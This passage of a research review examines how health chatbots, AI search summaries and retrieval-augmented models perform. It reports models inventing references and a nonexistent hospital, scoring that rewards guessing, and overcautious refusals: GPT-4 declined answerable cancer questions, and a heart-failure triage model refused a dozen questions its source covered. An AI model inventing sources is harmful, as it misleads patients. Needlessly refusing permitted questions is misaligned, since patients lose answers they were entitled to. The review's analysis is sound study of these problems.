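This helps explain how GPT-3.5 could answer 76 to 90 per cent of the 2022 TREC questions correctly, while an audit that included ChatGPT, running a version of the same model, found that half the answers were problematic and that the chatbots did not differ significantly in quality. A model may correctly answer that a supplement doesn't cure a disease and still recommend five others when someone asks for a list. Yes-or-no questions don't test for such recommendations. Difficult prompts can expose them,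 but cannot show how often an ordinary user gets bad advice. Tiller and colleagues acknowledge that their approach may have overstated the problem.

The rate of problematic answers is somewhat lower for patients' own questions. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* cites a study in which problematic answers to such questions ranged from 21.6 per cent for Claude to 43.2 per cent for Llama, and unsafe answers ranged from 5 to 13 per cent. The studies used different models and raters, so the difference can't be attributed to the prompts alone.

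Four of the five chatbots in the audit were no more than about six months old when the researchers tested them, but companies have since updated many of them. *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test, returning inaccurate and fabricated advice* (Hedrih, 2026) lists the versions as ChatGPT 3.5 (from 2022), Gemini 2.0, DeepSeek V3, Grok 2 and Meta's Llama 3.3. None of the five produced a fully accurate list of references, and newer models still invented references in the rosacea study. Depending on the test, fabricated references made up 18 to 50 per cent of those from ChatGPT-5.2 and 10 to 58 per cent of those from DeepSeek-V3.2.

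### Generated summaries above the search results

The choice between a search engine and a chatbot is less clear-cut than in 2024, because Google now places a generated summary, called an AI Overview, above many of its results. Google's Gemini model writes the summary and cites web pages, which is a form of RAG. For *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) ran 1,508 searches about pregnancy and baby care in April 2025. AI Overviews appeared for 84 per cent of them. Human raters judged 97 per cent of the summaries highly relevant, but only 11 per cent of the summaries advised the reader to consult a health professional.

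For 322 searches, Google showed both a generated summary and a featured snippet. The two were inconsistent in about a third of cases. Only about six pairs, or 1.8 per cent of all pairs, flatly contradicted each other, for example "safe" and "unsafe". Most of the other inconsistent pairs gave different numbers or conditions, for example on timing. Hu and colleagues also reused the lazy and diligent users and found that someone who read only the highlighted text would meet inconsistent answers more often, in 41 per cent of cases. They did not check which answer was medically right.

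Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) examined accuracy in *Does the Citation Matter?* In September 2026 they searched Google for 3,611 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's set of realistic health conversations with marking criteria written by physicians. AI Overviews appeared for 96 per cent of the questions. The Overviews cited fewer than half of the pages in Google's top five results, and relied more on commercial health sites and less on government and academic ones.

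After correction for the automated checker's known errors, the cited pages supported an estimated 57 per cent of the statements it could check, with a plausible range of 45 to 69 per cent. In one case, the summary advised a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, but this advice was not on any of the cited pages. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) found a much lower rate of unsupported claims, 11 per cent, but it covered simpler, non-medical searches and used a different checker.

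GPT-4.1 graded the summaries, giving them 54 per cent of the available points for accuracy and 22 per cent for completeness. Most of the lost accuracy points were for missing content rather than false statements. The summaries averaged only 283 words, and physicians had written the criteria with longer chatbot replies in mind. Where the physicians had named a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, 22 per cent of the summaries contained at least one such claim. The summaries did better on emergencies, where they advised seeking care with suitable urgency 95 per cent of the time.

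Summaries whose statements matched their citations were no more accurate than the others, and summaries without citations were about as accurate. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that Gemini may write largely from its training, or find citations after it has written the answer. They did not grade the ordinary search results for accuracy, so their study can't show whether readers would get more accurate information by skipping the summary and opening the links.

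These audits measure what Google displays, but the effect on people's health is much harder to trace. Menczer (2026) points out in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* that when such guidance harms someone, no record exists outside the platform and users have no way to report it.

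## Adding retrieved documents to a language model: three experiments with different results

Developers add documents to a language model to make its answers more accurate and easier to check. Three research teams tested this on health questions and got different results. On diabetes, digestive and kidney disease, models gave better answers without documents. On UK public health guidance, small models with documents did better than a far larger model without them. On a mixture of patients' questions and exam questions, documents made answers slightly worse, but in later tests with a better search, they improved most models' answers.

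### Diabetes and kidney questions from US government websites

*Does Domain-Specific Retrieval Augmented Generation Help LLMs Answer Consumer Health Questions?* (Fensore, Carrillo-Larco and colleagues, 2025) compared four open-source models with and without retrieved documents. The questions came from MedQuAD, a collection of 47,457 questions and answers from websites of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and specifically from the part covering the institute for diabetes and digestive and kidney diseases. The models did consistently better without documents, both on automatic scores and in qualitative assessments. With documents, they were competitive in a few areas, such as agreement with scientific consensus and avoiding harm.

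The NIH wrote these answers for the public, but the questions did not come from patients. *A Question-Entailment Approach to Question Answering* (2019), which introduced MedQuAD, generated them from section titles, using patterns written for each website. A section on symptoms in a page about kidney stones might become "What are the symptoms of kidney stones?" Such questions name the disease correctly and closely match the page, so their answers should be easy to find.

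Even so, precision@5 was only 0.15. The five results contained an average of 0.75 relevant texts, so the search found none for at least a quarter of the questions. By this count, more than four of the texts the models read were irrelevant, on average, if they read all five results. If each question has only one correct text, precision@5 cannot exceed 0.20, and 0.15 means that the search found that text for three quarters of the questions. If several texts could count as relevant, the maximum is higher and the search did much worse.

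The scoring may also have favoured the plain models. BLEU and ROUGE, two of the automatic scores, measure how many words and phrases an answer shares with a reference answer. ROUGE-L, a version of ROUGE, uses the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both. Suppose the reference is "You can take ibuprofen while breastfeeding". The wrong answer "You cannot take ibuprofen while breastfeeding" shares five of its six words in order and scores 0.83. The correct answer "Ibuprofen is safe for nursing mothers" shares only one word and scores 0.17.

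Length matters too. MedQuAD's answers run from 50 to more than 4,000 words, according to *MedLM* (2024), and the most relevant information usually comes first. A 200-word answer copied perfectly from the start of a 2,000-word reference has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1. ROUGE-L combines them like this:

score = 2 × 1 × 0.1 / (1 + 0.1) = 0.18

Scores of this size are normal on MedQuAD. Nourbakhsh and colleagues tested five open models on 1,000 of its questions, and all scored between 0.15 and 0.18 with or without retrieved documents. Retrieval lowered the score of both Llama models whichever corpus they used, but raised that of both Qwen models. Word overlap therefore doesn't always favour models without retrieval, and it probably isn't the whole reason for the result on diabetes and kidney disease.

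The system with the highest overlap score may also not be the most accurate. *RAG-X* (2026) tested the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on questions about clinical guidelines. The model was most accurate, at 0.71, when it received retrieved passages. But the share of its words that matched the reference was highest, at 0.34, when it received long guideline text that had not been narrowed down by a search.

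The models may also have seen the reference answers in training, since the NIH pages are public and developers train models on large amounts of web text. A model that had learned the NIH's wording would score well on overlap without any documents, while a RAG model might borrow the wording of a less relevant passage. Training exposure could also explain the qualitative assessments, because a model that has learned the NIH's advice gives better answers as well as ones closer to the reference. That advantage is real for common diseases, but it would disappear for guidance that changed after training.

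### Questions written from UK public health guidance

Feldman and colleagues chose conditions that suited retrieval much better. They divided 687 UK government documents on public health into 5,358 sections, and a language model wrote 7,929 multiple-choice questions, each from a single section. The software then searched those same sections, so every question had an answer in the corpus, probably in similar words.

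The researchers compared word search, eight embedding models and hybrid searches that combined the two. The table shows how often the section a question was based on appeared first, in the top five and in the top ten results.

| Search method | First (%) | First five (%) | First ten (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word search (BM25) | 65 | 87 | 91 |
| MedCPT embeddings | 24 | 51 | 63 |
| MedCPT embeddings with word search | 64 | 88 | 94 |
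| NV-Embed-v2 embeddings | 76 | 96 | 98 |
| NV-Embed-v2 embeddings with word search | 80 | 97 | 99 |

MedCPT, a small embedding model, did far worse than plain word search, even though its developers trained it on searches of PubMed, the main database of medical research. Adding word search improved every embedding model, especially the weak ones. The scores for these combinations are slightly too high, because the researchers chose the best weighting for each model on the same questions used to test it. The right section came first much less often when it was longer than 700 to 800 words.

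In an earlier test without retrieval, the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, answered 92.5 per cent of the questions correctly, and people who could make a quick web search scored 88 per cent. In the new study, ten of the eleven models beat GPT-4.5's score when given retrieved sections. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters reached 97.9 per cent, and Google's Gemma 3 with 4 billion reached 95.6 per cent. Only the smallest model, Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters, scored lower than GPT-4.5, at 66.4 per cent.

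A small model with the right page can therefore beat a large one without it, which matters to a health service that wants to run the software on its own computers. The result doesn't show that small models would match GPT-4.5 if GPT-4.5 had the same pages. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, scored highest at 99.5 per cent, but it had also generated the questions.

Multiple-choice questions probably make the gain look larger than it would be for patients' questions, which don't come with options. Models did well with one retrieved section, although it was the right one for at most 80 per cent of questions. Sometimes another section also contained the answer or helped a model rule out the wrong options. Feldman and colleagues cite research in which models' accuracy fell by an average of 39.4 per cent when the options were removed.

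The team therefore also had the models write their own answers to 760 of the questions, using 15 retrieved sections. A language model graded the answers. For medium and large models, 88 to 97 per cent of answers passed on completeness and clarity, but even the best model passed on faithfulness for only 64 per cent of its answers.

The grader saw only the section from which the question came, so it counted correct advice from another government document among the 15 as unsupported. The 36 per cent of answers that failed were therefore not all invented. But they often went beyond the question, and did so more often when the right section ranked lower. The extra material gives a reader more to misunderstand.

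Feldman and colleagues conclude that the multiple-choice gains largely carry over to written answers, but their evidence for this is weaker because they didn't grade answers written without retrieval in the same way.

### Following each fact from the search to the answer

In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) examined each step between the search and the finished answer. They used 100 questions that patients had asked doctors on an online consultation platform and 100 in the style of the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4o and the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 answered each question with and without retrieved documents.

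The corpus combined 23.9 million PubMed articles with textbooks, clinical guidelines and 29.9 million Wikipedia passages. The software used MedCPT to fetch 16 passages per question. Eighteen medical students and doctors in training then made 80,482 judgements, checking passages and answers against 1,924 "must-have statements", about ten per question. Each statement is a single fact that an adequate answer needs.

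The search was the weakest step. Only 21.8 per cent of the passages contained any of the needed facts, and for 31 per cent of questions, none of the 16 passages did. Together, the passages covered 40.7 per cent of the needed facts. The search found more of them for patients' questions (53.6 per cent) than for exam questions (27.8 per cent), perhaps because an exam question describes a patient and leaves the reader to work out the disease.

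The models then made poor use of what the search had found. GPT-4o cited 48.5 per cent of the relevant passages and Llama 27.4 per cent, and more than half of the retrieved passages that each model cited were irrelevant. The cited passages covered 30.6 per cent of the needed facts for GPT-4o and 22.1 per cent for Llama. Some references didn't come from the search, including 34.5 per cent of Llama's. The researchers checked a sample of these and could not confirm that 77.2 per cent existed. If the sample was typical, about a quarter of Llama's references may have been invented.

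Finally, the experts found no factual errors in 68 per cent of the answers GPT-4o gave without documents and 62 per cent of those it gave with them, a difference of 12 answers in 200. Llama's share fell from 39.5 to 38.5 per cent, or by two answers. Both models also gave slightly fewer complete answers with documents. The experts agreed only moderately on what counted as factual, so the small differences are uncertain.

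The next table shows the percentage of needed facts that each model's answers covered, grouped by what happened to the evidence for those facts. Partly covered facts count as half.

| Evidence for the needed fact | GPT-4o without documents | GPT-4o with documents | Llama without documents | Llama with documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search found it and the model cited it | 63.7 | 66.8 | 51.9 | 57.1 |
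| Search found it but the model didn't cite it | 63.2 | 58.8 | 52.0 | 50.7 |
| Search missed it | 58.1 | 56.4 | 46.7 | 39.4 |

The bottom row shows how documents can do harm. When the search missed the evidence for a fact, Llama included the fact less often than it had without any documents. It seems to have relied on the retrieved passages and left out facts it would otherwise have included. The gains in the top row are less certain, because a model that mentions a fact is also more likely to cite a source for it.

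Irrelevant passages can also lead to false claims. Kim and colleagues describe an answer in which GPT-4o called 400 mg the safest single dose of ibuprofen. The study it cited had used that dose but measured how the body processes the drug, not its safety. When the question was whether poison ivy is contagious, the search returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama used them in its answer.

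### A better search and a filter

Kim and colleagues then combined two existing remedies. To improve the search, the model first wrote an answer from memory, and the software searched for texts similar to that answer rather than to the question. This helps when a question lists symptoms but the evidence names a disease. To remove irrelevant passages, the researchers trained a small model on 3,200 of the experts' judgements to accept or reject each passage. If it rejected them all, the main model answered without documents.

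They tested the remedies on 2,374 questions from five medical question sets and on 1,278 JAMA Clinical Challenges, which are published case puzzles. The table shows by how many percentage points each method raised or lowered a model's accuracy, compared with the same model without documents.

| Model | Medical questions: ordinary RAG | Medical questions: improved RAG | Case puzzles: ordinary RAG | Case puzzles: improved RAG |
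|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | +2.1 | +6.6 | −0.3 | +5.0 |
| Llama 3.1 (70 billion) | +0.7 | +2.6 | −0.7 | +3.5 |
| GPT-4o | +0.2 | +0.5 | −2.2 | +2.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.6 | −1.0 | −5.0 | −1.0 |

The improved version beat ordinary RAG for all nine models and beat using no documents for seven. The exceptions were GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5 with 27 billion parameters, the two that scored highest without documents. Ordinary RAG clearly worsened GPT-5.4's performance, and the remedies removed most of that harm.

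Many errors remained after these remedies. When experts checked 27 of the case puzzles, 36.3 per cent of the passages Llama cited were still irrelevant. Searching with the model's own answer can also return the wrong evidence. For one sick child, the model suspected parvovirus, so the search returned evidence on parvovirus and missed the true diagnosis, an infection called ehrlichiosis.

In another test, models suggested diagnoses from dermatology notes. The remedies raised the accuracy of Llama's first suggestion by 10.5 percentage points. But clinicians who reviewed 40 of these cases found that the model had missed a severe or urgent diagnosis in six, the same number as with ordinary RAG and with no documents. None of these later tests used questions in patients' own words, so it is unclear how much the remedies would help a health chatbot.

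### A 64.7-point gain that does not measure truth

Lewis, Thio and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence*, report a much larger benefit. They built a RAG system on 300 guidelines from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), the main body that writes clinical guidelines in the UK. They tested it on 70 questions they had prepared from the guidelines. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 99.5 per cent for faithfulness with retrieval and 34.8 per cent without. GPT-4.1 scored 99.3 per cent with retrieval and 59.6 per cent without.

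Lewis and colleagues describe this as a dramatic reduction in hallucinations. But the faithfulness score is the share of an answer's claims that a grading model can infer from a source text. The researchers told the plain models to use only NICE guidelines but didn't give them any. A plain model's answer can therefore lose marks for a true claim that the NICE text doesn't mention.

One of the 70 questions asks which babies are more likely to develop severe jaundice. The reference answer lists four factors: birth before 38 weeks, a sibling who needed light treatment for jaundice, a mother who plans to breastfeed exclusively, and visible jaundice in the first 24 hours. A plain model that names all four and adds heavy bruising from the birth, which doctors also recognise as a risk, would score 4 out of 5 although its whole answer is true, while a model that names only one of the four would score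 1 out of 1.

Some of the plain models' unsupported claims were probably wrong, since a model without the text has to recall NICE's exact advice from memory. The number is unknown because the study's seven clinicians rated only the answers written with retrieval. The score for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 58.9 to 88.3 per cent when it could search NICE's website, which suggests that much of the gap depends on access to the NICE text.

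The clinicians rated GPT-4.1 more accurate than o4-mini (98.7 per cent against 96.6), although o4-mini had the slightly higher faithfulness score. On average, each clinician judged three of o4-mini's 70 answers unsafe and one of GPT-4.1's. Most of the unsafe answers were incomplete; some, for example, left out part of the criteria for cancer screening. Wong, Ali and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that an answer drawn accurately from its sources can still be dangerous to a patient.

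### Why the results differ

Several of these studies tested Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, so the effect of documents can be compared on the same model. The table shows the percentage of multiple-choice questions it answered correctly. The question sets vary in difficulty, so only the two scores within a row are comparable.

| Study | Questions | Texts searched | Without documents | With documents |
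|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nourbakhsh and colleagues | Three sets of medical exam and knowledge questions | PubMed, textbooks or one of two online question-and-answer sites | 82.8 | 77.3 to 80.9 |
| Kim and colleagues | 308 exam-style questions | PubMed, textbooks, guidelines and Wikipedia | 49.4 | 45.8 |
| Feldman and colleagues | Questions written from UK guidance | The same UK guidance | 92.5 for the best model, GPT-4.5 | 97.9 |

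Retrieval helped when the questions came from the texts that the software searched. In *RAG-X*, for example, retrieval improved nearly every score on questions about clinical guidelines. Nourbakhsh and colleagues tested this more directly by changing the corpus while keeping the model and questions the same. Experts wrote one of their question sets, BioASQ, from PubMed articles. Retrieval from PubMed raised Llama's ROUGE-L score on these questions from 21.7 to 27.4 out of 100, while retrieval from the answers on a medical advice website lowered it to 19.9. On the other six sets of open questions, retrieval usually changed the score by less than one point.

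Search quality also matters. With its better searches, Feldman's software placed the right section among the first five for about 95 per cent of questions, while Kim's search found nothing useful for 31 per cent. Part of this difference probably comes from Kim's use of MedCPT, an embedding model that also did badly on UK guidance. But Kim and colleagues found no consistent improvement with a newer model, so the huge mixed corpus and the difficulty of the questions probably matter more.

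Irrelevant search results can make a model's answers less accurate. Nourbakhsh and colleagues selected 100 research questions that the retrieved texts contained enough information to answer. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters answered 41 per cent correctly without documents and 66 per cent with them. After the researchers added 20 unrelated documents, its score fell to 26 per cent. The test was harsh because the unrelated texts greatly outnumbered the useful ones, but Fensore's models also appear to have received mostly irrelevant texts.

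Stronger models have less to gain from retrieved documents. If a model can already give the textbook answer, retrieving the textbook adds nothing, but an irrelevant passage can still lead it to a wrong answer. This explains why the gains in Kim's tests shrank as models improved. If the pattern continues, models newer than GPT-5.4 will gain even less from general medical texts.

*Enhancing Large Language Models with Domain-specific Retrieval Augment Generation* (2024) found something similar within one subject, eye health. Retrieval lowered the average accuracy rating of answers to consumer questions from 3.52 to 3.23, although the answers' use of evidence improved. The rating fell most on cataracts, where the model had done best without documents, from 3.91 to 3.41. On the retina, where it had done worst, the rating rose from 3.21 to 3.35, though that gain could be due to chance.

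Models may therefore need little help with everyday questions. In *Dr. GPT Will See You Now, but Should It?*, Mingole, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) collected 212 model answers to health questions from students and staff at a US university. Physicians judged about 76 per cent of them valid. GPT-4o did best, at about 85 per cent. Seven medical professionals also compared answers with and without retrieval, and their preferences varied by model.

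Multiple-choice scores, like the yes-or-no scores in the search engine comparison, do not reflect omissions or needless additions. Retrieval therefore looks best when answering a test question takes a single fact from a known document, and less impressive when experts check everything in a long answer.

### Is search the weak point?

Roberts, Bedrick and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor*, predict that missed evidence will become a bigger problem for clinical AI than invented claims. They discuss tools that search a patient's own record, for example to summarise the history of one illness. If the summary includes an invented diagnosis, a doctor can follow the link to the original note and see that it isn't there. But if the search misses a note, nothing on the screen shows that it is missing. To find it, the doctor would have to read the whole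 record, which the tool is meant to make unnecessary.

Roberts and colleagues also argue that language models improve faster than search. In 2020 a basic search system from the 1960s won the first round of TREC-COVID, a contest in searching coronavirus research. By the third round, when developers had data for tuning their systems, newer methods were clearly better. Progress in search is also hard to measure, because nobody can read a large collection closely enough to find every relevant text a search missed.

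Kim's figures support this prediction. Of every 100 facts that an answer needed, the search failed to find about 59. GPT-4o then failed to cite evidence for another 10 and Llama for another 19, so most of the failures happened in the search. But the figures also weaken one part of the argument, that links let a doctor catch invented claims. This works only if the links lead to relevant text, and more than half of the retrieved passages that the models cited were irrelevant.

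Nourbakhsh and colleagues argue instead that the main obstacle is how models use evidence. Even on the 100 questions for which the search had found enough information, Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters, one of the largest models in the study, scored 35 to 38 per cent with documents and 38 per cent without them. The researchers acknowledge that stronger models may use evidence better. If they do, search would become the main obstacle, as Roberts and colleagues predict.

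A missed text matters less when the model's training already covered the facts in it. Without documents, GPT-4o covered 58 per cent of the facts that Kim's search had missed, because they were general medical knowledge. Training does not cover one patient's allergies or one hospital's rules, so the model cannot supply them if the search misses the relevant note.

Roberts and colleagues know of no large study that measures the effect of missed evidence in clinical tools. In an ongoing study, all eight clinicians interviewed so far raised hallucinations as a concern. None had seriously considered missed evidence until the interviewer mentioned it, but all eight then agreed that it was a significant concern.

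## Cancer questions in Japan: fewer false answers, more unanswered ones

A multiple-choice test requires a model to pick an answer, but a chatbot on a health website can decline to answer. Nishisako, Higashi and Wakao (2025), in *Reducing Hallucinations and Trade-Offs in Responses in Generative AI Chatbots*, counted both false answers and unanswered questions. With a trustworthy source, their chatbots gave fewer false answers but left more than half of the questions unanswered.

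### Three sources and two models

Japan's National Cancer Center runs a public website called the Cancer Information Service (CIS), which doctors and other health professionals write and review. The researchers, some of them from the Center, built six chatbots from two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Each model had one version that searched the CIS website, one that used the top ten Google results, and one that had no documents.

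The researchers selected 62 questions in Japanese. They based 31 on material from the CIS website. The other 31 reflected common concerns on Yahoo! Answers, a public question-and-answer site, and the researchers confirmed that the CIS website did not cover them. The questions included "Can garlic treat cancer?" and a request for a hospital in Sapporo for a friend with bile duct cancer. Each chatbot answered each question once, which gave 372 replies. The researchers gave the chatbots a standard instruction to say so if they didn't know the answer.

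One author, a clinician with eight years' experience at a university hospital, rated the replies and asked a senior cancer doctor about doubtful ones. The abstract describes two independent reviewers, but the paper lists having only one as a limitation. A reply counted as false if it contained invented names, wrong information, or a claim without evidence that could lead to harm. For example, some chatbots said the turkey tail mushroom was effective against cancer, and the two chatbots without documents listed a Sapporo hospital that does not exist. The researchers found clear errors in about two thirds of the false replies. The rest stated claims with certainty but without medical evidence.

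### What happens to 100 questions

The next table scales the study's counts to 100 questions, half of which the CIS website covers. The last column gives the percentage of each chatbot's answers that were false.

| Chatbot | Answered, nothing false | Answered, something false | Unanswered | False share of answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIS, GPT-4 | 35 | 0 | 65 | 0 |
| CIS, GPT-3.5 | 45 | 3 | 52 | 7 |
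| Google, GPT-4 | 35 | 13 | 52 | 27 |
| Google, GPT-3.5 | 58 | 23 | 19 | 28 |
| No documents, GPT-4 | 63 | 37 | 0 | 37 |
| No documents, GPT-3.5 | 60 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

The first column is an upper limit on correct answers because it includes vague replies, such as that garlic "is said to have" preventive effects. Of the 372 replies, 35 were vague, and the researchers do not report which chatbots gave them.

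The abstract makes the Google chatbots look safer than they were. It gives false-answer rates of 6 per cent for GPT-4 with Google and 10 per cent for GPT-3.5 with Google, but these figures cover only the 31 questions that the CIS website could answer. Over all 62 questions, the rates were 13 and 23 per cent.

Both CIS chatbots declined every one of the 31 questions not covered by the CIS website. The Google chatbots gave 38 answers in 62 attempts, and 17 of those answers (45 per cent) were false. Without documents, the models answered all 62 times, and 21 answers (34 per cent) were false. The numbers are too small to show that searching Google made the answers worse, but there is no sign that it made them more reliable. Japanese websites about cancer treatment often contain harmful claims, and the models had no way of checking the pages they read.

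The researchers estimate that the odds of a false answer (the number of false answers divided by the number of others) were 9.4 times as high with Google as with the CIS website. The CIS chatbots gave 2 false answers and 50 others, and the Google chatbots 22 and 58, so a rough calculation gives (22/58) / (2/50), or about 9.5. If the CIS chatbots had given four false answers instead of two, the ratio would have been only about 4.6, which is why the researchers' range is so wide, from 1.2 to 17.5. GPT-4 gave no false answers with the CIS website, but it gave only 22 answers in total. A chatbot that got one answer in ten wrong would still have about a 10 per cent chance of making no mistakes in 22 answers.

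### The price of a cautious model

GPT-4 declined 9 of the 31 questions that the CIS website could answer. Nishisako and colleagues suggest that a fault in the search or in how they stored the pages may be the cause. But GPT-3.5 used the same website and declined only one, so GPT-4's caution probably explains most of the nine.

GPT-3.5 answered at least eight of the nine questions that GPT-4 declined, and it gave only two false answers in all. Declining those nine questions therefore avoided at most two false answers and lost at least six that contained nothing false. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a false answer does.

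The share of unanswered questions also depends on what patients ask. By design, the website did not cover half of the test questions. If it covered 90 per cent of real questions, and the chatbots behaved as they did in the test, the unanswered share would fall from 65 to 36 per cent for GPT-4 and from 52 to 13 per cent for GPT-3.5. Nobody knows what share of real questions from cancer patients in Japan the website covers. On MomConnect, about 30 per cent of past replies fell outside the common templates.

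### Two scores that mislead in opposite directions

GPT-4 with the CIS website gave no false answers, so it would rank first if a hospital judged chatbots only by that count. With only one page of the website, it would decline almost every question and still rank first. Measuring false answers as a share of answered questions doesn't solve this, because a narrow corpus also limits a chatbot to questions for which it has a good text.

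A test can hide the same weakness if it only asks questions that its texts can answer. In *The Geometry of Queries*, Yang, Amar and colleagues (2024) tested search methods on 630 short texts about diabetes and high blood pressure that the health technology company Verily had prepared for its patients. A language model wrote the test questions from those texts, and another step removed new questions that the texts could not answer. Such a test can compare search methods fairly, but it can't show how many patients would ask about something the texts don't cover.

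If the hospital instead counts only acceptable answers and treats a refusal as an error, GPT-4 without documents ranks first with 63 out of 100, although 37 of its answers were false. GPT-4 with the CIS website ties for last place. This scoring treats a refusal as no better than a false answer that leads a patient to buy mushrooms to treat a tumour.

Most tests of language models use this second kind of score. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that such scoring encourages developers to build models that guess, because a guess might earn a point while "I don't know" earns nothing. An earlier version, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), extends the argument to RAG, because guessing can still earn points whenever the search fails to produce a confident answer.

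OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) illustrates the effect with two of the company's models on a test of general knowledge. The older o4-mini got 24 per cent of questions right and 75 per cent wrong, and left 1 per cent unanswered. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22 per cent right and 26 per cent wrong, and left 52 per cent unanswered. If only right answers count, the older model scores two points higher, despite giving almost three times as many wrong answers.

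### How the ranking changes with the cost of a wrong answer

A fairer score gives one point for an acceptable answer, nothing for a refusal, and a penalty for a false answer:

score = acceptable answers − cost × false answers

The penalty for a false answer is the number of acceptable answers needed to make up for it. Here are the scores for 100 questions at five penalties, with the best score in each column in bold.

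| Chatbot | Cost 0 | Cost 0.5 | Cost 1 | Cost 3 | Cost 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIS, GPT-4 | 35 | 35 | 35 | **35** | **35** |
| CIS, GPT-3.5 | 45 | 44 | **42** | **35** | 16 |
| Google, GPT-4 | 35 | 29 | 23 | −3 | −81 |
| Google, GPT-3.5 | 58 | **47** | 35 | −10 | −145 |
| No documents, GPT-4 | **63** | 44 | 26 | −48 | −271 |
| No documents, GPT-3.5 | 60 | 40 | 19 | −61 | −303 |

Four of the six chatbots can score highest, depending on the penalty for a false answer. GPT-4 without documents is best when the penalty is less than a third of a point. GPT-3.5 with Google is best between one third and two thirds of a point, and GPT-3.5 with the CIS website is best between two thirds and 3 points. When the penalty is more than 3 points, GPT-4 with the CIS website is best.

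These turning points depend on very few answers. If GPT-3.5 with the CIS website had given one false answer instead of two, it would have scored highest until the penalty for a false answer reached 7. With four false answers, it would only have tied for first, at a penalty of exactly 1. The broader result, that a CIS chatbot scores highest once the penalty for a false answer equals the credit for an acceptable one, is less sensitive to such changes.

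The penalty for a wrong answer also determines how sure a chatbot should be before it answers. If its probability of being right is p, answering scores p − (1 − p) × penalty on average, which is above zero only when p is greater than penalty / (1 + penalty). The chatbot should therefore answer only if it is more than 50 per cent sure when the penalty is 1, 75 per cent when it is 3, and 90 per cent when it is 9.

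Kalai and colleagues propose stating this threshold in the test question, so that a model can adjust. They tried it with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,326 general knowledge questions. With penalties of 3 and 9 for a wrong answer, all four scored below zero, so a model that declined every question would have done better. In *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), a study of medical questions, adding an explicit option to abstain affected models more than altering the questions did. But the chatbots in Japan that answered without documents never declined, so permission to decline may not be enough.

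The harm a false answer does depends on the question. An invented hospital wastes a phone call, while a false cure may delay treatment. Refusals can also do harm, because a patient who gets no answer may ask elsewhere. If everyone whom GPT-4 with the CIS website turned away then asked GPT-4 without documents, about 23 of the original 100 patients would end up with a false answer, down from 37. This assumes that the nine covered questions GPT-4 with the website declined were no harder than the rest. A refusal is more useful if it tells the patient whom to ask, but only 18 of the 116 refusals in the study did this.

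Users also notice a missing answer more easily than a false one. *Development and Nationwide Multicentre Evaluation of Guideline-Grounded Large Language Model Chatbots* describes chatbots for rheumatology, the treatment of joint and autoimmune diseases. Users disliked 190 of the 2,671 replies they rated, 125 of them because the reply was insufficient. A developer who relies on such ratings will feel pressure to make the chatbot answer more, even if its answers become less accurate.

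GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 are old models, and current ones would probably give fewer false answers. In *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information*, newer chatbots gave mostly accurate answers to patients' questions about cancer tablets, but the answers were only moderately complete and were hard to read. *Safety and quality of public chatbots for lung cancer prognostic information* found that five public chatbots, tested in April 2026 with questions about the outlook for lung cancer patients, still differed substantially in safety and accuracy. A better model gives fewer false answers at any given level of caution, but its developers still have to choose that level.

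### Sorting heart failure questions before answering them

In Nishisako's CIS chatbots, the model that wrote the answer also decided whether to decline the question. Zhang, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Question Answering on a Heart Failure Dataset*, made that decision in a separate step before the search. They hope to add a chatbot to Medly, a Canadian app that lets heart failure patients message nurses only during working hours.

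The researchers sorted 109 questions that patients or their carers might ask into three groups. The system should directly answer the 66 factual questions, such as which tests diagnose heart failure. For the 17 questions about managing the illness, it should first advise the person to consult a professional and then quote general guidance. It should decline the other 26, which fall outside its source website, The Heart Hub, or call for urgent care, a diagnosis or a specific treatment. GPT-3.5 then sorted the questions, with five examples of each group in its instructions.

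| Correct handling | GPT-3.5: answer | GPT-3.5: answer with a caution | GPT-3.5: decline | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 43 | 15 | 8 | 66 |
| Answer with a caution | 2 | 11 | 4 | 17 |
| Decline | 0 | 0 | 26 | 26 |

GPT-3.5 put 80 of the 109 questions (73 per cent) in the right group. It correctly identified all 26 that it should decline, and 27 of its 29 mistakes were too cautious. Fifteen of those did little harm, since the person would still get an answer after some advice to see a professional. The other 12 were needless refusals, nearly a third of the 38 questions it declined, because the website had an answer. One was about what to do about dizziness while taking ACE inhibitors or ARBs, two common types of heart medicine, and another was about whether to take these medicines with food.

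During the day, a patient with one of these questions could message a nurse, but at night, when the chatbot is supposed to help, there would be nobody to ask until morning. The chatbot's fixed refusal says that it lacks the information and suggests consulting a professional if the person has concerns. It sends the same message whether the question is unrelated or needs immediate care, whereas MomConnect sends a separate text for emergencies.

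The perfect score on the 26 questions is also less reassuring than it looks, because GPT-3.5, the model being tested, had drafted the questions and proposed the first label for each. Two researchers then reviewed the labels. The questions are tidier than real ones, and the researchers acknowledge that the system struggles with abbreviations and everyday terms. They have not yet tested it with patients.

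### What the second filter removed

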